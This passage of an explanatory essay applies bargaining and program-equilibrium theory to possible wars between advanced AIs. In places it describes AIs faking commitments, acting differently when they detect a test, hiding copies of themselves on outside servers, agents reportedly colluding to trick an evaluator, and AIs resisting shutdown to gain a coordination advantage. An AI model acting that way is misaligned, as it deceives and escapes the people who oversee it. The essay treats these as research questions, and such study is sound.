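The example also shows what would prevent the war. If A's chance next year fell only to 0.25, B could offer it as much as 1.35 in total, and they could settle without a binding promise. They could also settle if each side lost 0.2 in a war instead of 0.1, since A would then get 1.2 from war and up to 1.3 from peace. B might therefore benefit from limiting its own growth. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid attack. An AI might similarly hand over chips or power stations, which are harder to take back than a promise.

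Powell's general rule is that peace fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the amount B could secure by force rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while a war would waste only 0.2.

For sides that care about a long future, the rule becomes especially simple. If the rising side's chance of winning jumps by D, and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, peace fails when

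D × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose two AIs start equal, but one doubles its strength every three months and the other every six. After a year the faster one is four times as strong. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the slower AI's chance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so D is 0.3. By Powell's rule, the slower AI would attack at the start of the year unless war destroyed more than about 23 percent of everything the two could ever divide. A year's output would be too little to compensate it for a permanently worse position. The growth rates are invented, but differences of this kind are common in forecasts of AI development and very unusual between countries, whose economies and armies take decades to overtake one another.

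In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same reasoning to governments that fear an American lead in AI. The United States could promise not to threaten those governments' survival, but Patell and Guest see two reasons the governments might doubt the promise. If AI made the United States vastly richer, a penalty for breaking the promise that looks enormous today might look trivial. The country's aims might also change as overwhelming power came within reach. Changing aims seem at least as serious a problem for AIs, since developers might replace the model that made the promise with one that has different goals.

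Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the future is uncertain. If a rival doubts that AI will make the leader dominant, or that the leader would abuse that dominance, fairly modest reassurance may be enough to stop the rival from attacking. Bargaining is harder when the sides keep their strength secret, but not knowing how far power will shift can give the weaker side a reason to wait.

Powell also describes how peace can fail without any shift in power. Sides that can't trust each other have to keep devoting resources to defence, which can eventually use up more than a war would destroy. Suppose two equally strong AIs each held half of all resources and had to devote 15 percent of the total to defence for as long as both survived. Each would be left with 35 percent. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the total and end the rivalry, each could expect 40 percent on average from fighting.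 Each would keep 50 percent if both disarmed, but again neither can credibly promise to do so.

### Prizes that can't be shared

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Fearon mentions the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, and Clifton and colleagues give the example of a holy site. For AIs, such a prize might be control of the only computing centre large enough for some project, or the choice of a single goal for a joint successor.

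Even then, the sides don't have to fight. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, they could draw lots with the same odds. A would expect 0.6 from the lottery instead of 0.5 from the war, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts for this reason. The sides could also take turns, or one could compensate the other with something else.

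Two sides could draw lots for a prize they can't divide, but the loser would still have its weapons and could fight for the prize anyway. Powell therefore concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. He compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. Clifton and colleagues treat indivisibility as a separate problem when the sides have no way to draw lots. Two AIs could probably generate a random number that neither could rig, so Powell's view seems closer to the truth for them.

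### Misjudging each other

Two AIs might also fight because each misjudges what the other will do. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. If each is confident enough that the other will swerve, both drive on and crash. Each driver's choice is reasonable given what they expect the other to do, but both expectations are wrong.

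In the bargaining model, this can happen when both sides would prefer any of several deals to war. Suppose those deals give A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. A might demand 0.68 while B insists that A take no more than 0.52. Either split would be better for both than fighting, but the two demands add up to more than the whole prize. If both AIs have already committed to fight rather than concede, their commitments are incompatible, and being able to make credible promises doesn't help.

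Researchers disagree about how seriously to take coordination failure as a cause of war. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to agree if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. Powell calls such failures at best a weak explanation for war. Clifton and colleagues disagree because they assume only that each AI chooses well given its beliefs, not that it knows what the other has decided. If both have already committed themselves, talking comes too late.

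### Why there may be few other causes

Clifton and colleagues believe their list is nearly complete for agents that maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probability. They argue for this informally, by elimination.

Game theorists have proved that if two AIs have no secrets from each other, can make commitments that depend on each other's, and can draw lots together, any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. So if every equilibrium involves waste, either the AIs have secrets, or they can't make such commitments, or they need to draw lots and can't.

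If AIs fight even though a peaceful equilibrium exists, there are three possible explanations. They may have misjudged each other. They may have settled on an equilibrium that is worse for both, as when two hunters each chase a hare because neither expects the other to help hunt the stag. Or one of them may refuse to cooperate because it fears meeting a rival that punishes cooperators. The paper considers the last two explanations unlikely.

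The argument looks sound given its assumptions, but many real wars don't fit them. An AI that reasons badly under pressure could start a war for a reason that isn't on the list. The list also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Military AIs under government command would make those cases relevant again, and a large group of AI copies could have a similar problem if the copies' goals drifted apart.

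### AIs that wouldn't mind a war

In the cases so far, both sides want to avoid the damage. If one side doesn't, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting.

A spiteful AI wants its rival to do badly even when this brings it no other benefit. Suppose A and B each count a loss to the other as half as good as an equal gain for themselves. In the original example, where p = 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, the bargaining range shrinks from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between about 0.57 and 0.63. If each cared about the other's losses as much as its own gains, the range would disappear, because whatever one lost by fighting, the other would count as an equal gain.

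An unforgiving AI would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than the settlement it prefers. If two such AIs prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one.

An AI that prefers risk would rather take a gamble than a safe share of the same average size. An AI might have this preference if its main project needed most of the available energy to work at all, because half the energy would then be worth much less than half as much as all of it. Suppose A values a share x at x². War is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of 0.71 to get that much value, and B will concede only 0.7, so no fixed division works. Powell's lottery still works, because both sides prefer a draw that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 to a war with the same odds. A preference for risk therefore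 leads to war only when the AIs can't trust a lottery.

Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would lose nothing by going to war. They worry more about mild forms of preferences such as spite, which narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war without eliminating it. An AI that is slightly spiteful and unsure of its rival's strength has less room for error than one that is only unsure.

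### How training could produce them

Training could accidentally favour spite in an AI, most simply by rewarding it for beating others rather than for doing well. Computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Players in a tournament occasionally get the chance to secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any of their own. A player rewarded only for its own points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank would always do it, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

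Rewarding only the winners can also encourage risk-taking. A strategy with a 10 percent chance of coming first and a 90 percent chance of coming last may earn more than one that reliably finishes in the top twenty. The incentive to harm others is strongest when there are few competitors. With only two, making the opponent lose a point is as good as gaining one. In a large field, the competitor harmed is seldom a close rival.

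In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe other ways AIs could become spiteful. Spite can work as a bargaining tactic, because opponents give way to an AI that seems willing to hurt itself in order to hurt them. An AI trained to imitate people might also learn spite from them, since humans often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

AIs could become unforgiving in a way that developers would find hard to notice. Suppose several AIs in training learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them betrays another, the punishment is never carried out, so training never corrects its harshness. The first betrayal might come after the developers had released the systems.

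Some evidence suggests that competitive training makes language models behave worse, though not that it makes them spiteful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models on games that set individual gain against the common good, rewarding each player only for its own score. The models started out fairly cooperative and became greedy in every game. But a greedy AI would still take 0.6 of the prize over a war worth 0.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises 2025 work by El and Zou, who found more harmful behaviour in models they had tuned to win an audience's approval against competitors. Competition may have an effect even without further training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models showed more antisocial traits after playing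 competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

The behavior closest to spite appears in *neuralFOMO* (2025), where models allocated points to themselves and a peer. Llama-4-Maverick often made choices that reduced the peer's points, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B reliably chose the cooperative option and explained it in terms of fairness. Choices in a points game don't establish that a model wants to harm anyone, but they suggest that such tendencies vary with how developers build and train a model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found an even wider spread across 25 models, with cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. These rates shifted unpredictably from one version of a model to the next.

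Developers could easily avoid some of these pressures. Oesterheld suggests splitting contestants into two groups, where each contestant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so hurting an opponent doesn't improve a player's rank. Developers can also score models on their own results and remove games that one side can win only at the other's expense. Training mostly on solitary tasks may leave an AI poor at cooperation, but it gives the AI little practice in harming rivals.

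Macé and colleagues think an AI known to be less spiteful might get worse offers from more spiteful rivals, though they expect the effect to be small. They are much less sure that the changes would last. A model might learn in training not to harm its opponents and still have quite different goals once it became far more capable, and they say it is very unclear how the behavior learned in training relates to those later goals.

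## How could AIs make agreements that hold?

People mostly keep agreements because of courts, reputations or the fear of retaliation. None of these works well between two powers when either could destroy the other in a surprise attack. Advanced AIs might have other ways to hold each other to a deal, because they are software. They could read each other's code, for example, or hand everything they own to a new AI they built together.

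### Programs that read each other

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a scorched-earth weapon that can burn the other's mines, fuel depots and factories. Each must decide whether to keep or scrap its weapon without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B scraps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A scraps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

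Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by keeping its weapon, and the same is true for B. So both keep their weapons and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both scrapped them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fearon's two gunslingers are in one too, and a promise to disarm is worthless in both cases.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player hand the decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. A could submit a program that scraps A's weapon if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it. If B submits the same program, both sides scrap their weapons. If B submits anything else, A's program keeps the weapon and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back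 to papers from 1984 and 1988.

The program removes the commitment problem from this game. It commits A to act in a certain way only if B has bound itself in a stated way, which is called a conditional commitment. B doesn't need to trust A's promise, because B can read the code that will carry it out.

But the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a change that has no effect on what the program does, such as an added comment, is enough to break the deal. If two AIs from different companies followed the same rule but were written in different programming languages, both would keep their weapons. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".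 Each program could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

### Programs that prove things about each other

A more flexible program would respond to what its rival does rather than to how the rival's code is written. The obvious method is to run a copy of the rival and observe what it does. But if the rival does the same, each simulation starts another one inside it, and neither program finishes.

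Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it. In the weapons game, FairBot scraps its weapon only after proving that the rival will scrap its own. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no rival can get FairBot to disarm alone.

Two FairBots would both disarm, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Each disarms if it can prove that the other disarms, so without the theorem it seems equally possible that both would find a proof or that neither would. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both AIs scrap their weapons. If a proof of X exists, both programs will find it and scrap their weapons, which makes X true. The proof system can establish this from the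 two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs will find that proof and disarm.

This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages or somewhat different proof systems. FairBot also disarms when its rival would have disarmed no matter what, which earns it 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer a program called PrudentBot, which has an extra test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its rival would refuse to cooperate with a program that never cooperates. In the weapons game, the programs would earn the following:

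| Payoff to the AI using: | against copy-only | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against "always scrap" | against "always keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Always scrap | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

PrudentBot matches or beats the others against every rival except the program that rewards only its own copies, partly by exploiting programs that disarm unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

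The outcome can depend heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its rival won't. It always loses to a program like FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its rival will, as long as both search equally hard for a proof. In the weapons game, it would get 0 and FairBot would get 4.

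*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a small change that lets simulation work too. Suppose a program scraps its weapon 5 percent of the time without looking at its rival. The rest of the time, it simulates the rival and copies what the rival does. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually scraps its weapon without looking, after about twenty steps on average. Each program outside it copies that choice, so both sides always disarm. Against this program, an AI that always keeps its weapon would get a payoff of 4 with 5 percent probability and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.15, much worse than the 3 it would get if both disarmed. This method suits rivals whose code is hard to understand, because the program only has to run that code.

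Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". The agents would need a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code, and the searches for proofs might take impossibly long.

### Seeing only part of the other side

Two real AIs might learn something about each other without seeing everything. Duclaux and colleagues proved that such partial knowledge can be useless. Suppose each side can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently. A can then show B a program that scraps the weapon and run a lookalike that keeps it. B knows this, so if each side settles on one program, the only stable outcomes are those that existed before either could see the other's code. In the weapons game, that means both sides keep their weapons.

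Testing has the same weakness. If B tests A on a thousand cases, A can still behave differently in any situation it can tell apart from a test. The simulation method above also fails against an AI that can tell when it is in a simulation, because the AI can disarm in the simulation and keep its weapon in reality.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight simple programs. Each program received a probability estimate of which of the eight it was facing, and the researchers varied how much of the uncertainty this estimate removed. Some programs cooperated only if the estimate gave at least an 80 percent chance that they were facing a suitable partner. These programs never cooperated in any equilibrium when 47 percent of the uncertainty was removed, but at 48 percent full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a 50 percent threshold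 needed only 14 percent of the uncertainty removed, or 7 percent when the researchers measured similarity by the programs' code rather than their behaviour. Programs with a 100 percent threshold needed complete transparency.

The figure of 48 percent comes from eight toy programs and one set of payoffs, so it is weak evidence about real AIs. The sharp threshold is more interesting because, if something like it holds for advanced AIs, years of progress in inspecting them might not make peace any more likely, and then a small further improvement might make agreements possible. Duclaux and colleagues are more worried than pleased by this, because AIs that can cooperate can also collude when humans use one to monitor another.

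### Neural networks are hard to read

Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. A network's goals may be so mixed up with the rest of its workings that nobody can separate them out. Reading a rival's code might then reveal little about what it intends to do.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network compute, is the most direct attempt to solve this problem. By late 2026 it had not made program equilibrium practical for large models. Duclaux and colleagues wrote that November that much work remains to connect their small programs to large language models. They expect interpretability to help by identifying what inside a model lets other AIs predict its behaviour.

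AIs might get around the problem without reading each other's minds. A and B could each put their weapons under the control of a short program that the other can check completely, even if the AI that wrote it is opaque. B would then have to make sure that the program controls every weapon A has, which is closer to ordinary arms inspection. AI systems are already good at checking programs. In about two months, language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results, although the programs they proved things about were tiny.

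Language models can also read code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. An approximate reading is much easier to get than a proof, but a rival can write code to mislead the reader. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind and found that both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

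### What conditional commitments can achieve

In the weapons game, what the two sides should agree on is clear. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) considers a harder case, in which two sides can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give up, neither gets anything. Whatever the other does, each side does better by fighting, so both fight and get 2 each. The best outcome that treats them equally is a fair draw for the prize, which is worth 5 to each on average. They can't get this by tossing separate coins, because sometimes both would fight and sometimes both would give up. Even with the best odds, separate coins would get them only about 3.1 each on average.

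Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments can make the fair draw stable. The same holds for any other average outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone, which here is 2. Their theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of choices. The commitments are voluntary, since either side can refuse to make one and play the original game.

The two sides can run the draw without a neutral referee. Suppose A should win with probability 0.6. Each side secretly picks a number between 0 and 1 and seals it in an envelope. They then open both envelopes, add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. A gets the prize if the result is below 0.6. If A picked 0.83 and B picked 0.45, the sum is 1.28 and the result is 0.28, so A wins. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't change the odds. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. If either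 side refuses to take part, the other is committed to fighting, so refusing earns at most 2.

This solves the problem of prizes that the sides can't divide. It also answers Powell's objection that the loser of a lottery could fight anyway, because the commitment now includes accepting the result.

Conditional commitments can go wrong if they are badly worded. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The theorem avoids such loops by having each commitment respond to the text of the other, rather than to the action the other produces.

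Kalai and colleagues' method also relies on assumptions that AIs might not meet. Both sides have to know what every outcome is worth to the other, and each side's commitment has to be visible to the other side's commitment. Kalai and colleagues say their method extends to more than two players if the players who punish a cheat can act together. They describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life.

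Commitments also have to last. The players choose their commitments once, and the commitments then take effect. In the earlier example of a fast-growing AI, B could have prevented a war by binding itself to give A 0.35 of next year's prize. B could use a program to bind itself, but only if it couldn't rewrite the program next year, when it would be much stronger and would want to.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only which outcomes can be stable, not which one will happen. In the weapons game, both sides keeping their weapons is still an equilibrium, even if they can read all of each other's code. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would usually be enough. Barasz and colleagues are less optimistic, because programs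 like theirs turn other games into a bargaining problem, and the theory doesn't show how to resolve it. They expect that three AIs would find it even harder to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

### Revealing strength without revealing secrets

The theorem also doesn't account for secrets. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether a war would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 or 0.3, so it demanded 0.9 of the prize and accepted a 40 percent chance of war.

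If A could check B's cost of war, both could do better by agreeing that A gets 0.88 of the prize if that cost is high and 0.68 if it is low. A would average 0.8 instead of 0.74. B would get 0.12 instead of 0.1 if its cost is high, and 0.32 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from war if its cost is low.

B might still refuse to let A look. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which a country could prove its strength by admitting its rival's inspectors. The country also has a weak point in one of two places. The rival doesn't know which, and it won't risk a sneak attack because guessing wrong would do it too much harm. But inspectors sent to measure the army would also find the weak point. So a strong country keeps them out, and if the rival was already fairly sure that the country was weak, they go to war.

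DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making the disclosure conditional. B's program reveals B's strength only if A's program has committed to reveal A's private information in return and to carry out the agreed settlement, which can include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and punishes A. They prove that with such programs, any settlement that wastes nothing can be stable if each side expects at least as much as it could secure without the deal. In theory, this removes private information as a cause of war.

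The program reuses the trick of occasionally cooperating without checking the other program, which prevents an endless loop of programs checking each other. This means a cheat can sometimes gain a little. If the program cooperates without checking 1 percent of the time, a cheat can expect to gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

There is an awkward practical problem, which is that A has to read B's code to check B's commitment, and the code may contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the part that makes decisions separate from the part that holds private information, and showing only the first. Another possibility is to have copies of both AIs inspect each other inside a secure box:

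1. Each AI puts a copy of itself into the box. The copies can read all of each other's code but can't act on anything outside.
2. The copies work out what the two commitments require and which facts each side has agreed to reveal.
3. They report only those results to the original AIs.
4. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

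Human inspectors can't do this, because they go home remembering what they saw. But both AIs have to trust the box. If A designed the chips, B has to worry about a hidden channel, and if they build it together, they have to cooperate to some extent before they have the tool meant to make cooperation safe. B also has to know that the copy in the box is the same as the AI that controls A's weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and the power to commit that their method requires.

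### Building a joint successor

Two AIs could also merge into one. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. A merger avoids some of this, but the people in the merged company still have their own interests, so somebody has to keep monitoring them. AIs might avoid that problem too by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and property to it.

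Dai thinks a successor that both sides build together would be much easier to check than a promise from an existing AI. An existing AI could show one program and run another, but both sides can inspect each part of a joint successor as they build it, and they only have to do so once. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single AI.

A war that A would win with probability 0.9 shows what a merger adds. In this example of Dai's, both sides know the odds, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, it still has its army and can attack anyway. B's total risk of conquest is then

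0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Fighting would be safer for B than accepting the draw, so B would refuse unless it cared more about the trillion dollars than about the extra risk. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control. A joint successor avoids both problems if the two sides hand over their armies to it before the draw, because A would have nothing left to attack with if it lost.

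A merger would also help with the problem of an AI that is growing fast. If A merges with fast-growing B this year, next year's growth belongs to their successor, and no separate B exists to demand better terms. Of all the tools, merging most directly addresses the shifts of power that Powell thought made war likely.

Giving the successor an average of the AIs' goals may not satisfy both of them. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines one AI that wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. Each counts success as 1 and anything else as 0. They can't both succeed, but both fail if they ruin each other or split everything equally. A successor that maximised the average of their goals would choose whichever goal it was more likely to achieve. If paperclips had a 95 percent chance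 and staples 94 percent, it would make paperclips every time, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. The staple AI would agree to a fair coin toss, which would give it about a 47 percent chance of success. But a successor with the averaged goal would still make paperclips if the coin landed on staples. The AIs would have to toss the coin after giving up their weapons and before setting the successor's goal, or build a successor that breaks the usual rules of rational choice.

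Different beliefs cause similar trouble. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance. A try would then be worth only 1.35, so the successor would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can predict this and would rather not merge. They could tell the successor to try both combinations, but then it would no longer be acting on a simple average of their beliefs.

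Software can also copy itself, which makes cheating easier than it is for a person, who has only one body and can't easily hide from the police. An AI that agreed to merge with a rival into a single successor could hand over everything it openly owned and leave a copy of itself on a rented server on another continent. The copy would be weak at first if the successor controlled the chips, power stations and robots. But it might know the successor's design well enough to attack it, and the rival would have to consider this before agreeing to merge. Both sides can check what goes into the new AI, but it is much harder to check that neither has kept a copy elsewhere.

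### Whether AIs would coordinate better than humans

Dai returned to mergers in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicting that AIs will coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than humans do. Dai also predicted that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them too.

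Critics have replied that AIs might be worse at coordinating than humans. Humans share a body plan, an evolutionary history and a fairly narrow range of motives, so they can often guess what other people want. AIs could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking, and might find each other harder to predict. DiGiovanni and Clifton also worry that if a neural network's commitments are implicit in its billions of numbers, an AI trained by another company may be unable to recognise them unless the two companies planned for it. Rival companies and governments have little reason to plan for this, although their AIs are the ones most likely to fight.

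A milder objection is that coordination will improve gradually. Human cooperation has grown over the past few centuries, and more capable AIs may continue that trend without suddenly ending conflict. Evolution also gives reason for caution. Groups that cooperate do well, but an individual that benefits without contributing can do better still, which is one reason animals still fight.

Dai replies that AI developers, or competition between AIs, will eventually explore a far larger range of possible minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at coordination than humans, which will give them an advantage over the rest. Likewise, AIs with goals that others can read and combine can merge and outcompete equally intelligent AIs without such goals. Free riders are less of a problem for this argument than they seem, because Dai means cooperation with a way to ensure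 that it is mutual. FairBot is a simple example, since nobody can take advantage of it.

The reply is persuasive about the long run, but selection needs time and many competitors. The first few advanced AIs will be products of their developers' training methods, and developers currently train AIs mostly to solve tasks alone. Those first AIs could fight a war before any selection for better coordination had occurred.

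AI agents have already cooperated to some extent without any of these tools. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. That is more self-sacrifice than standard game theory predicts, but these agents shared a goal, unlike AIs on the edge of war.

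Selection for coordination might also work against human control. Dai pointed out in a 2019 post that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, AIs under human control would be at a disadvantage against those that have escaped it.

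## When could AIs' power to bind themselves fail or backfire?

An AI that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand. Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same prize. If B can see that A will fight rather than accept less than 70 percent, B may do best to settle for 30 percent. B could have done the same to A by committing first, so each has a reason to commit quickly. If both lock in such demands at about the same time, they are committed to a war that neither wants.

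### Committing first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat themselves unless doing so would invite many more threats. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

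Suppose two AIs split a prize worth 1 equally if neither binds itself. If only one binds itself to demand 0.7, the other accepts the remaining 0.3. If both bind themselves to demand 0.7, they fight and get 0.1 each.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| A binds itself | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B binds itself. Binding is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q to A, and staying flexible is worth 0.5(1 − q) + 0.3q, so binding is better when q is below one half. If each AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will bind itself, both bind themselves and war is certain. If their estimates are accurate, each binds itself half the time and they fight a quarter of the time. They then average 0.4 each, less than the 0.5 each would get if neither could bind itself.

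Kokotajlo explains that one AI commits "first" if the other learns of that commitment before making its own, even if the first commitment doesn't come earlier by the clock. An AI that studies its rival carefully before deciding may find that the rival has already bound itself, and then have to adapt. So each AI has an incentive to commit before thinking much, when it is most likely to choose badly.

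Even an AI that only wants to protect itself from bullies could end up in a war this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

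For example, suppose A and B divide 100 power stations, and A could use all of them but B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will see the other's request as bullying and will fight.

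Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might not see this coming in time. It might make its commitments while it is still fairly naive, because waiting to become wiser gives its rivals time to commit. Threats and costly fights are rare among people, but this may not hold for AIs. An AI can make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. People also fight more where no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, though a later note on his post ranks them among the most important things to think about.

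### Why perfect credibility isn't a cure

The 0.7 example assumes that both AIs are perfectly believable. They fight because each chose before it knew the other's choice. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a similar case. Two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60 percent of a resource, but checking the other's successor takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either has finished checking.

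The AIs could add an escape clause, under which an AI drops its demand if it discovers that the demand clashes with another's. But if B can see A's escape clause, B can safely demand 0.7 and wait for A to back down, so A may prefer a commitment without one. A waiting period before any commitment became binding would give both sides time to notice a clash, but it could start a new race over who confirms or withdraws last.

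AIs that can read each other's code can even gain from being stubborn. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their owners. Each owner prefers a different time, but both would rather meet at the other's time than not meet at all. A clever assistant might accept the other's time if the other program always insists on it, and otherwise insist on its own. If each assistant expects the other to be clever in this way, its best response is to always insist, so both insist and the owners never meet.

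More intelligence might not lead the AIs to the same demand. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, points out that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts when they can't compute everything. There may be no single rational bargaining method for them to discover.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could avoid a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still held the much weaker view that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

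### When a little more credibility does harm

Clifton and colleagues warn that progress toward perfect commitment and perfect openness might not help prevent war, even if achieving both would prevent most wars. If AIs could make more believable threats, they might make more of them, and some would fail and have to be carried out.

Suppose A demands 0.2 from B and threatens to do 0.4 of damage to B if it refuses. A would also lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. There is a 30 percent chance that B is stubborn and never gives in. Otherwise, B gives in if the damage it expects is greater than the demand.

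| Chance that A would carry out the threat | Damage B expects if it refuses | Does A make the threat? | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | No, because B would always refuse | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | Yes, because B usually gives in | 0.09 |
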